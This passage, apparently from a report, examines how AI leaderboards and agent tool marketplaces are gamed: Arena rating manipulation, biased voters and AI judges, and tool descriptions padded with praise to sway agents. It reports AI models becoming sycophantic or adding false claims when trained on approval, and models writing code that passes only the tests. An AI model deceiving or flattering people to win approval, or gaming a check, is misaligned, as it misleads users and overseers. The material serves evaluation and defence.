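Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to rank competitors from paired contests. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, give the formula. If model $A$ has strength $\xi_A$ and model $B$ has strength $\xi_B$, then

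$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A} + e^{\xi_B}}.$$

Arena rescales the strengths to resemble chess ratings, so a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning. Suppose only two models, $A$ and $B$, compete, and $A$ has won 60 of their 100 battles. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so $A$ leads by $400 \log_{10} 1.5 \approx 70$ points. If $B$ wins the next ten battles, the record becomes 60 to 50, the odds fall to 1.2, and the lead shrinks to about 32 points.

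With many models, Arena estimates the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes, recalculating them from the full record instead of adjusting scores after each battle. It can rank two models that have never been compared directly by using their results against shared opponents. A vote has the same effect on the scores whether the voter chose an answer because it was correct or because it looked good.

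### Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, took second place on Arena. The public version puzzled people who had tried it, because it seemed worse than models ranked below Maverick. Meta had entered a different version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had customized this version to appeal to human voters and hadn't been clear enough about it. LMArena released the results of more than 2,000 battles, added the public version to Arena and tightened its rules.

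According to Surge AI, a company that sells human-graded data, the customized model responded with bulleted options, bold text and emojis instead of a simple answer when someone asked it the time.

Meta's is the best-documented case of a developer tuning a model for a ranking that people use to choose models. Meta had put "Experimental" in the tuned model's name, so the dispute is partly about how clear its disclosure was. But a router that relied on the score would have sent requests to the public model, which was not the version that had been scored.

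### Testing many versions in private

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena's rules favored large developers. Arena published scores only for models that became public, so a developer could test many versions and release the one with the best score. The researchers studied 2 million battles and found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased models on Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had tested 10. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

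Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually above the true value. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on LMArena's leaderboard, where they scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the two were consistent. They were, but a developer who can choose to publish the higher score still benefits from the error.

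The two sides disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' paper gives two inconsistent figures from its simulation: about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 from 20. LMArena replied that both figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes came in.

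A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate for versions that are equally good. After 3,000 votes, a score is typically off by about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points too high. A lead of 11 points corresponds to winning 51.6% of battles, and a lead of 100 points to 64%.

But a developer's versions usually differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model that were good at slightly different things. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If such a gap reflects a real difference, new votes won't remove it. LMArena considers it good that Arena helps developers find their best models. That is true when voters prefer the more accurate version, but when they prefer the one with more emojis, the developer has gamed the ranking, and the score doesn't distinguish the two cases. Willison was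 disappointed that Arena's response didn't address the incentive this creates.

Developers also gain data from Arena. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of this data. To test how much such data helps a model, they fine-tuned three copies of a small model on different data mixtures. GPT-4o then compared the copies' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena.

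| Share of Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena pointed out that this experiment involved no human voters. The model clearly got better at earning high scores from the AI judge without gaining general knowledge. It may also have become more useful to people who chat with it, which a multiple-choice exam can't measure.

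404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* described Arena as "frequently manipulated" by powerful companies. The study it covered shows that some companies tested far more models than others, which Arena allowed, but it doesn't show what those companies intended.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, developers may still test several versions in private, but a tested model's score remains "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release. A developer that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. These rules address lucky scores and a repeat of the Llama 4 episode. They don't stop a developer from training all its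 versions to suit voters' tastes, and Arena still shares conversations with developers that test unreleased models.

### Decoy models

A developer can also improve its model's rank by entering other models. Suppose $B$ beats $A$ in 55 of 100 battles and ranks first. $A$'s developer then enters a weak model $C$, which loses 80 of 100 battles to $A$ but only 65 of 100 to $B$. $A$ now has 45 + 80 = 125 wins and $B$ has 55 + 65 = 120. When all pairs meet equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking orders models by total wins, so $A$ moves into first place without having improved.

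Fleisig and colleagues tried this on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they looked for the decoy that helped it most and added ten copies of that decoy, along with copies of its battles. One model rose from 19th place to 4th, but gains of one to seven places were more typical. When they also added battles on the kinds of requests that suited the target model, the largest rise was 45 places. They didn't try this on the live site. Arena's main ranking has more than 5 million votes, and the number of fake entries or battles needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes.

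The presence of other models can distort a ranking even if nobody intends it. In the same data, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared in the most battles, raised six other models by one to three places.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving less weight to battles won by models that rank poorly. This weighting reduced the largest possible gain from decoys from 15 places to 8, but slightly raised the average possible gain, from 2.74 places to 2.81. A simpler defense is to limit how many similar models one company may enter. Because a decoy can't change how often $B$ beats $A$, a router with a few dozen candidates could also compare them all on the same requests and publish the results for each pair.

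Fleisig et al. and Zhang et al. show that people who send requests or cast votes can also manipulate scores and routers, but that is a separate security problem from candidates gaming them.

### What voters and AI judges reward

Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer included an invented quotation from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge has a commercial interest in making volunteers look careless, and some of the disagreements may be matters of taste. But few voters will look up a quotation before choosing between two answers, so a model that confidently makes one up can beat a model that says it isn't sure.

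Many operators use a language model as the evaluator instead because it is cheaper, but AI judges share many human weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists biases that researchers have found in them, such as favoring longer answers, following the majority's opinion, and overlooking faulty reasoning when the final answer is right. It cites evidence that made-up references and rich formatting sway both people and AI judges, and notes that reward models, which score answers during training, also favor length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) adds a preference for answers with specific details, such as numbers and technical terms, even when those answers are worse.

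However, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that one, Skywork, had no bias towards length. According to the paper, a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such differences between judges. An operator should therefore test a judge before relying on it, for instance by padding some good answers with empty sentences and checking whether their scores rise.

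Training on users' approval can produce flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too eager to please. The company said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in trials with users, although some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. A router that scored models by thumbs-up ratings would have favored the flattering version, even though OpenAI wasn't trying to game a router.

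Benchmarks encourage a different fault. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses whenever it is unsure can only gain. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs $k$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then gains by answering only if $p - k(1-p) > 0$, which means

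$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. An operator that runs its own tests can easily add this penalty and set its size according to how much a wrong answer harms its customers.

### Training models on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for approval makes models less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write sales pitches based on Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements based on candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

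For each training item, a model wrote two messages, reasoning in text before each one. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, then read both messages, gave their thoughts and picked a favorite. El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to reproduce the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the simulated people's thoughts.

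The trained models then competed against their original versions on the test items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims and other problems. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Job and model | Win rate against the original | Messages with false claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
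| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged risky behavior more often in posts. Rejection fine-tuning had similar effects, including making Llama's posts more accurate.

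A reader would never notice some of the false claims. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

The study's data show a weaker connection between sales gains and deceptive marketing than its summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. Llama's 6.3-point gain came with a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, and the 14.0% rise came with a gain of 5.9 points. The counts behind these percentages are also small. Llama's 14.0% rise was from about 23 misleading pitches out of 1,024 to about 27, while three checks of the original model's pitches found between 18 and 26. The increase in Qwen's false social media posts, from about 17 to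 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won at least as often on average, and misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% and populism by 19%. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of risky behavior fell slightly. The harm therefore depends on the audience as well as on competition.

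Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same share as in the simulations. Humans who reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts mostly agreed with them, but found that it had missed several cases of harmful encouragement.

The experiment doesn't involve a router, and its models are much smaller than the ones that attract most traffic. The simulated people also saw only the two messages, so they couldn't check any claims. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might notice and punish invented facts. But Arena's voters are often in much the same position as the simulated people, and so is an AI judge without access to sources. A developer that trains on such votes will probably get some extra false claims along with the extra wins, even if it never intended to deceive anyone.

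### Secret tests

An operator can write its own test and keep it private so that developers can't download the questions. At, say, $20 per question, 500 questions would cost $10,000, and experts in law or medicine would charge more. The developer of a closed model may still see the questions, because the model runs on the developer's machines and every question has to be sent there. Mixing the questions with ordinary traffic makes them harder to recognize, so it is also harder for a candidate model to behave differently under test.

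Developers also learn something about a secret test each time they see a score. A model that answers 80% of 500 questions correctly on average will typically vary by 1.8 points from one run to the next. A developer that submits 20 equally good versions can expect the best to score about 3.3 points too high. The operator should limit the number of attempts and test the winner again on new questions before announcing its score.

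Outsiders have to trust the organization that runs a secret test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on organizations that hide some or all of their evaluation. Wu and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark until after OpenAI had announced its results on it, and a later review found errors in some of the questions.

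Public questions are less of a problem when comparing hosts of the same model. If the developer trained on the questions, every host's copy benefits equally, so OpenRouter's own benchmark runs can still reveal a faulty host.

### Rotating tests

Replacing the questions regularly makes memorizing old ones less useful. If the new questions resemble what customers ask, a developer that trains for them is doing what the operator wants. But somebody has to keep writing and checking questions, and some of the new ones may repeat old ones. Even on Arena, where visitors write their own requests, Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

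Scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable either. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the mix of tasks gradually changed. When they withdrew one model halfway through, the final ranking differed from the ranking when all four stayed, because the withdrawn model's record came mostly from the old tasks. The operator should therefore test every current model on each new set, which multiplies the cost of running the test by the number of models.

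### Correcting for style

Style correction keeps the votes but estimates how much of each win comes from appearance. The operator adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula, giving

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \beta (s_A - s_B))}},$$

where $s$ measures a feature such as the length of the answer and $\beta$ is the estimated effect of that feature on voters. Suppose $A$ wins 60% of its battles with $B$ overall, but only half of those in which the two answers are equally long. The corrected formula then gives the models equal strength and attributes $A$'s other wins to length. Arena has offered a correction for length and formatting since 2024.

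Adjusting scores for answer length is the easiest of the remedies, since it needs no new votes. It does need the text of the answers, which Ong and colleagues left out of their training data. It can also be unfair because some answers are longer for a good reason, so a thorough explanation of a contract may lose credit along with a padded one.

Operators can correct a quality score only for features they measure. Words and headings are easy to count, but flattery, a confident tone and invented details are much harder to measure. If operators correct for length, developers who train on votes will probably drift towards features the formula still leaves out. That could be worse for users, because padding wastes their time while an invented fact may mislead them.

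### Results on the user's own tasks

The most reliable score comes from checking whether a model did the customer's job. A software company can run the code, and a company whose app summarizes legal letters can have a lawyer check a sample of summaries against the originals. A developer can hardly raise such a score without making the model better at the job, unless the model exploits a flaw in the check. For instance, a model can write code that handles only the cases in a test, and a rushed lawyer may approve a summary because it reads well. Clicks on a "helpful" button don't show whether the model did the job, since it can earn them with flattery.

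The main cost is checking answers. To distinguish reliably between a model that is right 85% of the time and one that is right 90%, the app would need about 700 checked summaries from each model. If a check costs $5, that is $7,000 for one pair of models, and the checks have to be repeated when a developer releases a new version. Small customers can't afford this. An aggregator could pool results from many customers if they agreed, but it would have to deal with confidential text and differences in how customers define success.

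A cheaper approach is to combine a few expert-graded answers with many votes. *Meta-Router* (2025) estimates the bias in the votes. The operator can compare the experts' grades with those voters or an AI judge would give for the same kind of request, and use the difference to correct the remaining votes. For example, if voters overrate a model by 10 points on contract questions but not on coding, the router can subtract 10 points from its score only on contract questions. The correction becomes outdated when developers change their models, so the operator has to keep having experts grade some new answers. It should choose them at random so that developers can't predict which ones will be graded.

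## Deciding how much to trust what tools and agents say about themselves

An agent usually chooses a tool based only on the name and description its maker wrote, much as early search engines had to trust the keywords on a page. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38* that the protocol doesn't validate tool descriptions, which can be any text.

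Agents that delegate work to other agents rely on similar text. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes a card at a standard web address with a list of its skills. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), these skills are self-reported, and the protocol has no way to verify them. The publisher can sign the card, as *We Have All the Cards* (2026) explains, but a signature shows only who published the card and that nobody has altered it.

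### What a few added sentences can do

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 258 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call tools correctly. Each request came with one suitable tool, and the researchers added a second that worked identically, editing only its description. They ran every test with the tools in both orders and counted how often the model used each one correctly.

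| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1: uses of edited tool per use of original | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion that the tool is the best and deserves priority | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim that somebody maintains the tool | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Longer text | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Example of how to use the tool | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Mention of a famous company or person | 1.1–1.4 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Several edits together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

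Across ten models, the average correct usage rate was 81.8% for tools with the assertive sentence and 7.3% for the originals. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was affected most and never used the original correctly when the assertive version was available.

Not all of these edits are gaming. Including an example in a tool's description can help a model call the tool properly, and MCP's designers recommend it. The users in this experiment also lost nothing, because both tools did the same job.

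*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automated the editing and used real tools. It covered ten tasks, such as forecasting the weather and validating email addresses, each with five suitable tools and 100 requests. For ten rounds, a language model revised one tool's name and description based on how often the agent chose it. The table shows how often agents chose the tool, including when the researchers had its description paraphrased in neutral language.

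| Agent's model | Original text | Best edited text | Edited text, paraphrased | Text edited to survive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19% | 74% | 63% | 68% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 33% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 30% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | 46% | 34% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 34% | 27% | 34% |

The study's headline figure, a rise from about 20% to as much as 81%, is for DeepSeek alone. It also somewhat overstates the method's effect because it comes from the best of ten rounds. If an agent chooses a tool 20% of the time on average, the best of ten rounds of 100 requests each would reach about 26% by chance.

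But makers don't need an elaborate method. A fixed set of boasts added to every description beat the ten rounds of editing on five of the six models and reached nearly 90% on Grok. Hiding usage figures from makers wouldn't stop them. An editing program given neither the users' requests nor the competing tools still reached about 60%, compared with about 80% when given both.

### Praise, facts and list order

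These edits mixed praise with factual claims. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested praise separately by requiring an agent to call one of two tools. Wang used four kinds of praise (superlatives, popularity, endorsements and promised results) and a script to confirm that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities. All four kinds together raised the praised tool's share of calls from 53% to 96% with GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, and from 47% to 90% with the somewhat larger GPT-5.4-mini. On tasks that Wang set aside until the analysis was fixed, the gains were 35 and 31 percentage points, respectively.

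Nano chose a tool 28 points more often after a checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, was added to its description, and 31 points more often after a single superlative was added. A maker who improved the resolution would therefore have gained no more traffic than one who added a superlative.

Wang also tested tools that couldn't do the job. Praise never led either model to a tool that covered the wrong region or language. When the problem was a numerical limit, nano picked the inadequate tool 16% of the time without praise and 51% with it, and mini's errors rose from 0% to 21%. Nano did worst when it had to convert units. With a 300-megabyte file and a choice between limits of 5 megabytes and 2 gigabytes, it picked the inadequate tool 50% of the time without praise and 80% with it.

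Larger models may be harder to sway. In a separate exploratory test of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least affected, but it still chose the sales-heavy description 68% of the time. The sales text in that test also included words about capability, so praise alone may not explain the result.

The order of the list also matters. When Wang gave nano and mini two identical listings, they chose the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Claude preferred the second, so being listed first doesn't help a maker with every model.

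Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, measured such preferences in seven models, again with ten groups of five equivalent tools. They rotated the list so that every tool appeared once in every position. If $P_i$ is the share of choices that tool $i$ receives, the bias is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{5}\right|.$$

A model that chooses one tool 60% of the time and each of the others 10% has a bias of 0.4, because 40% of its choices would have to change to make the shares equal. The seven models' average biases ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 between tools and from 0.17 to 0.50 between positions. Position mattered most when a model had no favorite tool.

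In these existing descriptions, promotional words correlated only weakly with a tool's popularity, between 0.09 and 0.13 in the three models for which the study gives figures. How closely the description matched the request was a better predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.41. These results are compatible with the experiments that added praise, because a sample of 50 tools is too small to rule out a moderate effect, and makers who wrote for human programmers may have used too little praise for it to make much difference.

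Tool makers may also be able to influence a model before it reads any description. After Blankenstein and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection tool, the tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A maker could try the same on future models by publishing many articles about its product online, though these would make up a much smaller fraction of a developer's full training data.

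### Neutral descriptions and random choice

Each maker has a reason to add praise even if all of them would be better off without it. Wang estimates that the full set of praise multiplies the odds that nano selects a tool by about 23. If two equal tools start with half the traffic each and one maker adds praise, that tool gets 23/24 of the traffic, or 96%. If the other maker does the same, both return to 50%. Adding praise takes only a few sentences and gains a maker 46% of the traffic, whether or not its rival has done the same.

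The simplest remedy is to rewrite every description in neutral language. This worked well against the fixed boasts in Sneh and colleagues' experiment, where the rate at which Grok chose the boastful tool fell from 89% to 23%, close to the fair share of 20%. It worked less well against descriptions produced by repeated editing, especially after the editing program had adapted to it, possibly because the paraphrasing left the tools' names alone and the editing program had changed those too.

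Filtering out suspicious descriptions was less promising. Sneh and colleagues tried a perplexity filter, which measures how unusual a text is to a language model. The edited descriptions were, if anything, slightly less unusual than the originals, and the two groups overlapped almost completely. A filter that also considered length separated them better, because the edited descriptions were much longer, but it could also penalize makers who document their tools thoroughly.

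An operator can instead replace prose with fields for facts such as the maximum file size. In Wang's tests with numerical limits, nano chose the capable tool 49% of the time when its rival's prose contained praise. This rose to 75% when the limits were in fields beside the praise, and to 88% when the praise was removed. A maker can still enter a false limit, and Wang didn't test any way of verifying the fields. But an operator can test a limit, unlike a superlative, and can check a maximum file size by sending one large file.

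Warning the agent worked less reliably. A "Sponsored" label cut the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models but hardly affected DeepSeek. A general warning that some tools were commercial partners affected only Claude, by 12 percentage points.

Blankenstein and colleagues tried removing the agent's preferences by having a small model list the tools that could do the job and a program pick one of them at random. With GPT-4.1 mini, the combined tool and position bias fell from 0.380 to 0.094. The small model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it left out 11% of the suitable ones. The tool descriptions were genuine, so the test doesn't show how the small model would handle a maker who lies about what a tool can do.

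Random choice also rewards makers for listing the same tool several times. If five makers each list one tool, each gets 20% of the requests. If one of them adds five copies, it has six of the ten listings and gets 60%. The operator can prevent this by drawing a maker first and then one of its tools, but only if it can tell when two accounts belong to the same maker. Even a fair draw gives an excellent tool no more requests than a barely adequate one, so the operator still needs evidence of quality.

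### Why weak agents can drive out strong ones

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 how hidden quality can ruin a market. If buyers of used cars can't tell good ones from bad ones ("lemons"), they will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality and the price further. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies this argument to agents. A customer can see that an agent claims to summarize contracts, but not how often its summaries are right.

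Suppose half the agents are right 92% of the time and the other half 55%, and a correct answer is worth $1. A customer who can't tell them apart will pay up to 73.5 cents per task. If a reliable agent costs 80 cents to run, its operator could profit at 92 cents but loses money at 73.5, and so leaves the market or switches to a cheaper model. Once only the weak agents remain, customers will pay no more than 55 cents.

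Mittal also gives an example of how hidden errors can compound. A planning agent hires agent A to review a contract, A passes part of the work to B, and B passes part to C. If each is right 85% of the time, the final answer is right about 61% of the time ($0.85^3 = 0.614$).

This assumes that the final answer needs all three agents to be right, that their errors are independent, and that nobody catches a mistake. If all three agents fail on the same contracts, the chain is right 85% of the time. If no two agents fail on the same contract, it is right 55% of the time. If the errors are independent but each caller catches and corrects half of them, the chain is right about 79% of the time. The example shows why a customer needs to know an agent's reliability, but it doesn't show that strong agents will leave the market.

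The market argument depends on three other assumptions. The first is that agents face no penalty for false claims, which is true when nobody checks their descriptions. The second is that customers never learn which agents are good. This is reasonable for a legal summary whose errors nobody notices, but much less so for code that fails when someone runs it. The third is that an agent's past work doesn't affect how customers treat it later, but customers who remember bad work or share their experience can pay a reliable agent more.

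Mittal proves that when claims cost nothing to make and nobody can verify them, no claim can separate good agents from bad ones. In an accompanying simulation, average reliability falls to 55% within a few rounds, but it stays near 92% if passing as reliable costs a weak agent 1.5 times what it gains. The simulation has the theory's assumptions built in, so it isn't evidence about any real market.

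The theory applies even when weak agents don't lie. A language model can sincerely overrate its own ability, and customers still can't tell its claim from an accurate one.

### Verified claims

A certificate can separate reliable agents from unreliable ones if it is much harder for an unreliable agent to obtain. Suppose a reputation for reliability is worth $1,000 a month. If a certificate costs a reliable agent $200 a month and an unreliable one $1,500, only the reliable agent would gain by buying it. If it costs both of them $200, both will buy it, and customers won't be able to use it to tell them apart.

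A customer can check an agent's claims by giving it a task with a known answer, or a third party can test the agent and sign the result. Mittal suggests that examiners publish their tests so others can repeat them, and that certificates expire when the agent's underlying model changes. These rules make it harder to fabricate a result, but a friendly examiner could still choose questions that suit the agent. An agent could also take the test with an expensive model and then serve customers with a cheap one. The third-party certificates that *A2ABreak* proposes explicitly don't cover how an agent behaves after the test.

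### Reputation from reported use

Faghih and colleagues argue that making models less sensitive to wording won't be enough, because nothing ensures that a tool's description matches what it does. They recommend giving agents information about how tools have performed for others.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose a system of this kind called AgentRank-UC. Every hour or day, each agent that hires others reports how many tasks it gave to each, how many succeeded, and totals for quality, delay, cost and risk. It doesn't reveal the requests or answers. The system turns these reports into a usage score $x$ and a competence score $y$ for each agent, and combines them into a ranking $r$:

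$$x = \alpha P^{\top}x + (1-\alpha)v, \qquad y = \beta Q^{\top}y + (1-\beta)w, \qquad r \propto x^{p}y^{1-p}.$$

The first two equations work like PageRank, with tasks instead of links. $P$ records how each caller divides its tasks among other agents, and $Q$ weights those tasks by the results the caller reported. The starting scores are $v$ and $w$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the reports count relative to them. The balance between usage and competence is set by $p$. If $p$ is one half, an agent that scores 0.4 on usage and 0.1 on competence ties with one that scores 0.2 on both.

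Krishanamachari and Rajesh expect callers to exaggerate successes and hide failures. They also expect groups of agents to hire each other to inflate their usage, and agents with bad records to return under new names. Their defenses include signing reports, randomly auditing 1–5% of the relationships between agents, giving newcomers less influence, and letting hired agents confirm how many tasks they received.

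Requiring the other agent to confirm each task catches a caller that invents tasks for a stranger, but not two colluding agents that confirm each other's false reports. An audit can more easily establish that a task took place than that the caller gave an honest opinion of the answer. Penalties also have to be large. If audits catch 2% of false reports and each false report earns a dollar, the penalty must be about $50 to make lying unprofitable on average.

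Giving every agent the same starting score would make link farms effective again. Suppose 99 honest agents hire only each other, while a dishonest one creates 100 fake agents and trades tasks with them. With $\alpha = 0.85$, the dishonest agent ends up with 23% of the total usage score, compared with 0.5% for the average honest agent. If only the honest agents receive a starting score, the dishonest agent's score falls to zero, as under TrustRank. Krishanamachari and Rajesh allow operators to favor verified agents in this way, but someone has to verify them. They tested AgentRank-UC only in simulation.

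### What researchers have seen in live marketplaces

Researchers have found little sign so far that makers of real tools are optimizing their descriptions. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers (programs that offer one or more tools) in the official MCP registry in August 2026. Afsar drew 400 at random from those that run on the user's own machine, and 48.8% started properly. The working servers offered 2,766 tools, and no two makers had written nearly identical descriptions. The comparison counted shared words, so it would miss a maker who reworded a rival's claims.

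Afsar also cites a study that followed 19,099 servers for almost 89 days and found that only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten. Makers who optimized by trial and error, as in *ToolTweak*, would rewrite their descriptions often. Another study, which Wang cites, found at least one quality problem in 97.1% of the descriptions of 856 tools. Many makers seem to neglect their descriptions, although none of these figures measures how much praise the descriptions contain. People have reported malicious instructions in descriptions on the Smithery and Glama registries, but these are security attacks rather than attempts to win more work.

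ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and on two other blockchains days later. Its rules forbid owners from rating their own agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings accumulated by mid-May.

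| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who appear to be fake or coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Registered agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

*AgentValve* (2026) reports that on each blockchain, a single top rating is enough to raise the median rated agent's score above 90, a minimum that a cautious customer might require.

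This is strong evidence that people manipulate a signal meant for choosing agents, but it doesn't show that the manipulation won anyone business. Xiong and colleagues identified suspicious reviewers from activity patterns, which can't show what the reviewers hoped to gain, and few of the registered agents offer a live service for hire.

ERC-8004 lets reviewers attach proof that they paid for the service, but ratings rarely come with evidence of a real transaction. An operator could ignore ratings that lack this proof. A dishonest agent could still buy its own services through other accounts, but the operator could make this more expensive by charging a fee on each transaction or by giving more weight to reviewers who have also paid many unrelated agents.

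## Testing whether candidates serve what they were measured on

The model name on a host's price list is also the host's own claim. The host returns only text, and a single answer rarely proves which model wrote it. A host that runs the right model could also run it more carefully when a request looks like a test. Checking which model a host runs costs less than checking whether it treats tests differently, and the methods are better developed, so an operator should usually start there.

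### Comparing collections of answers

Language models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so two identical copies of a model can answer the same request differently. Answers can differ even with the randomness turned off. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned it off for 100 requests to several hosts, and the answers never exactly matched those of a local copy, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

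Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers instead.

1. Choose 25 prompts. They used short fragments of Wikipedia in five languages, with an instruction to continue the text.
2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the host, and ten from a trusted copy of the published weights with the same settings.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same character.
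4. Calculate the distance between the two collections from these counts.
5. Repeat the calculation 1,000 times with both collections drawn from the trusted copy, to learn how large a distance arises by chance.
6. Flag the host if its distance is larger than 95% of those.

If $a_{PP}$ is the average agreement between two answers from the trusted copy, $a_{QQ}$ between two from the host, and $a_{PQ}$ between one of each, the distance is

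$$D = a_{PP} + a_{QQ} - 2a_{PQ}.$$

Suppose these averages are 12, 14 and 10 matching positions. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If the host served the same model with the same settings, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations with 250 answers from each side, the test's median detection rate, or power, was 77.4% for quantized or watermarked copies. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. The test always detected swaps between unrelated models but missed about a quarter of swaps between close relatives, such as the small and large versions of Llama 3.1.

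Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies offered for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They passed any endpoint that matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit weights, and still flagged 11. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and the code and data are public, so a rival can repeat the work.

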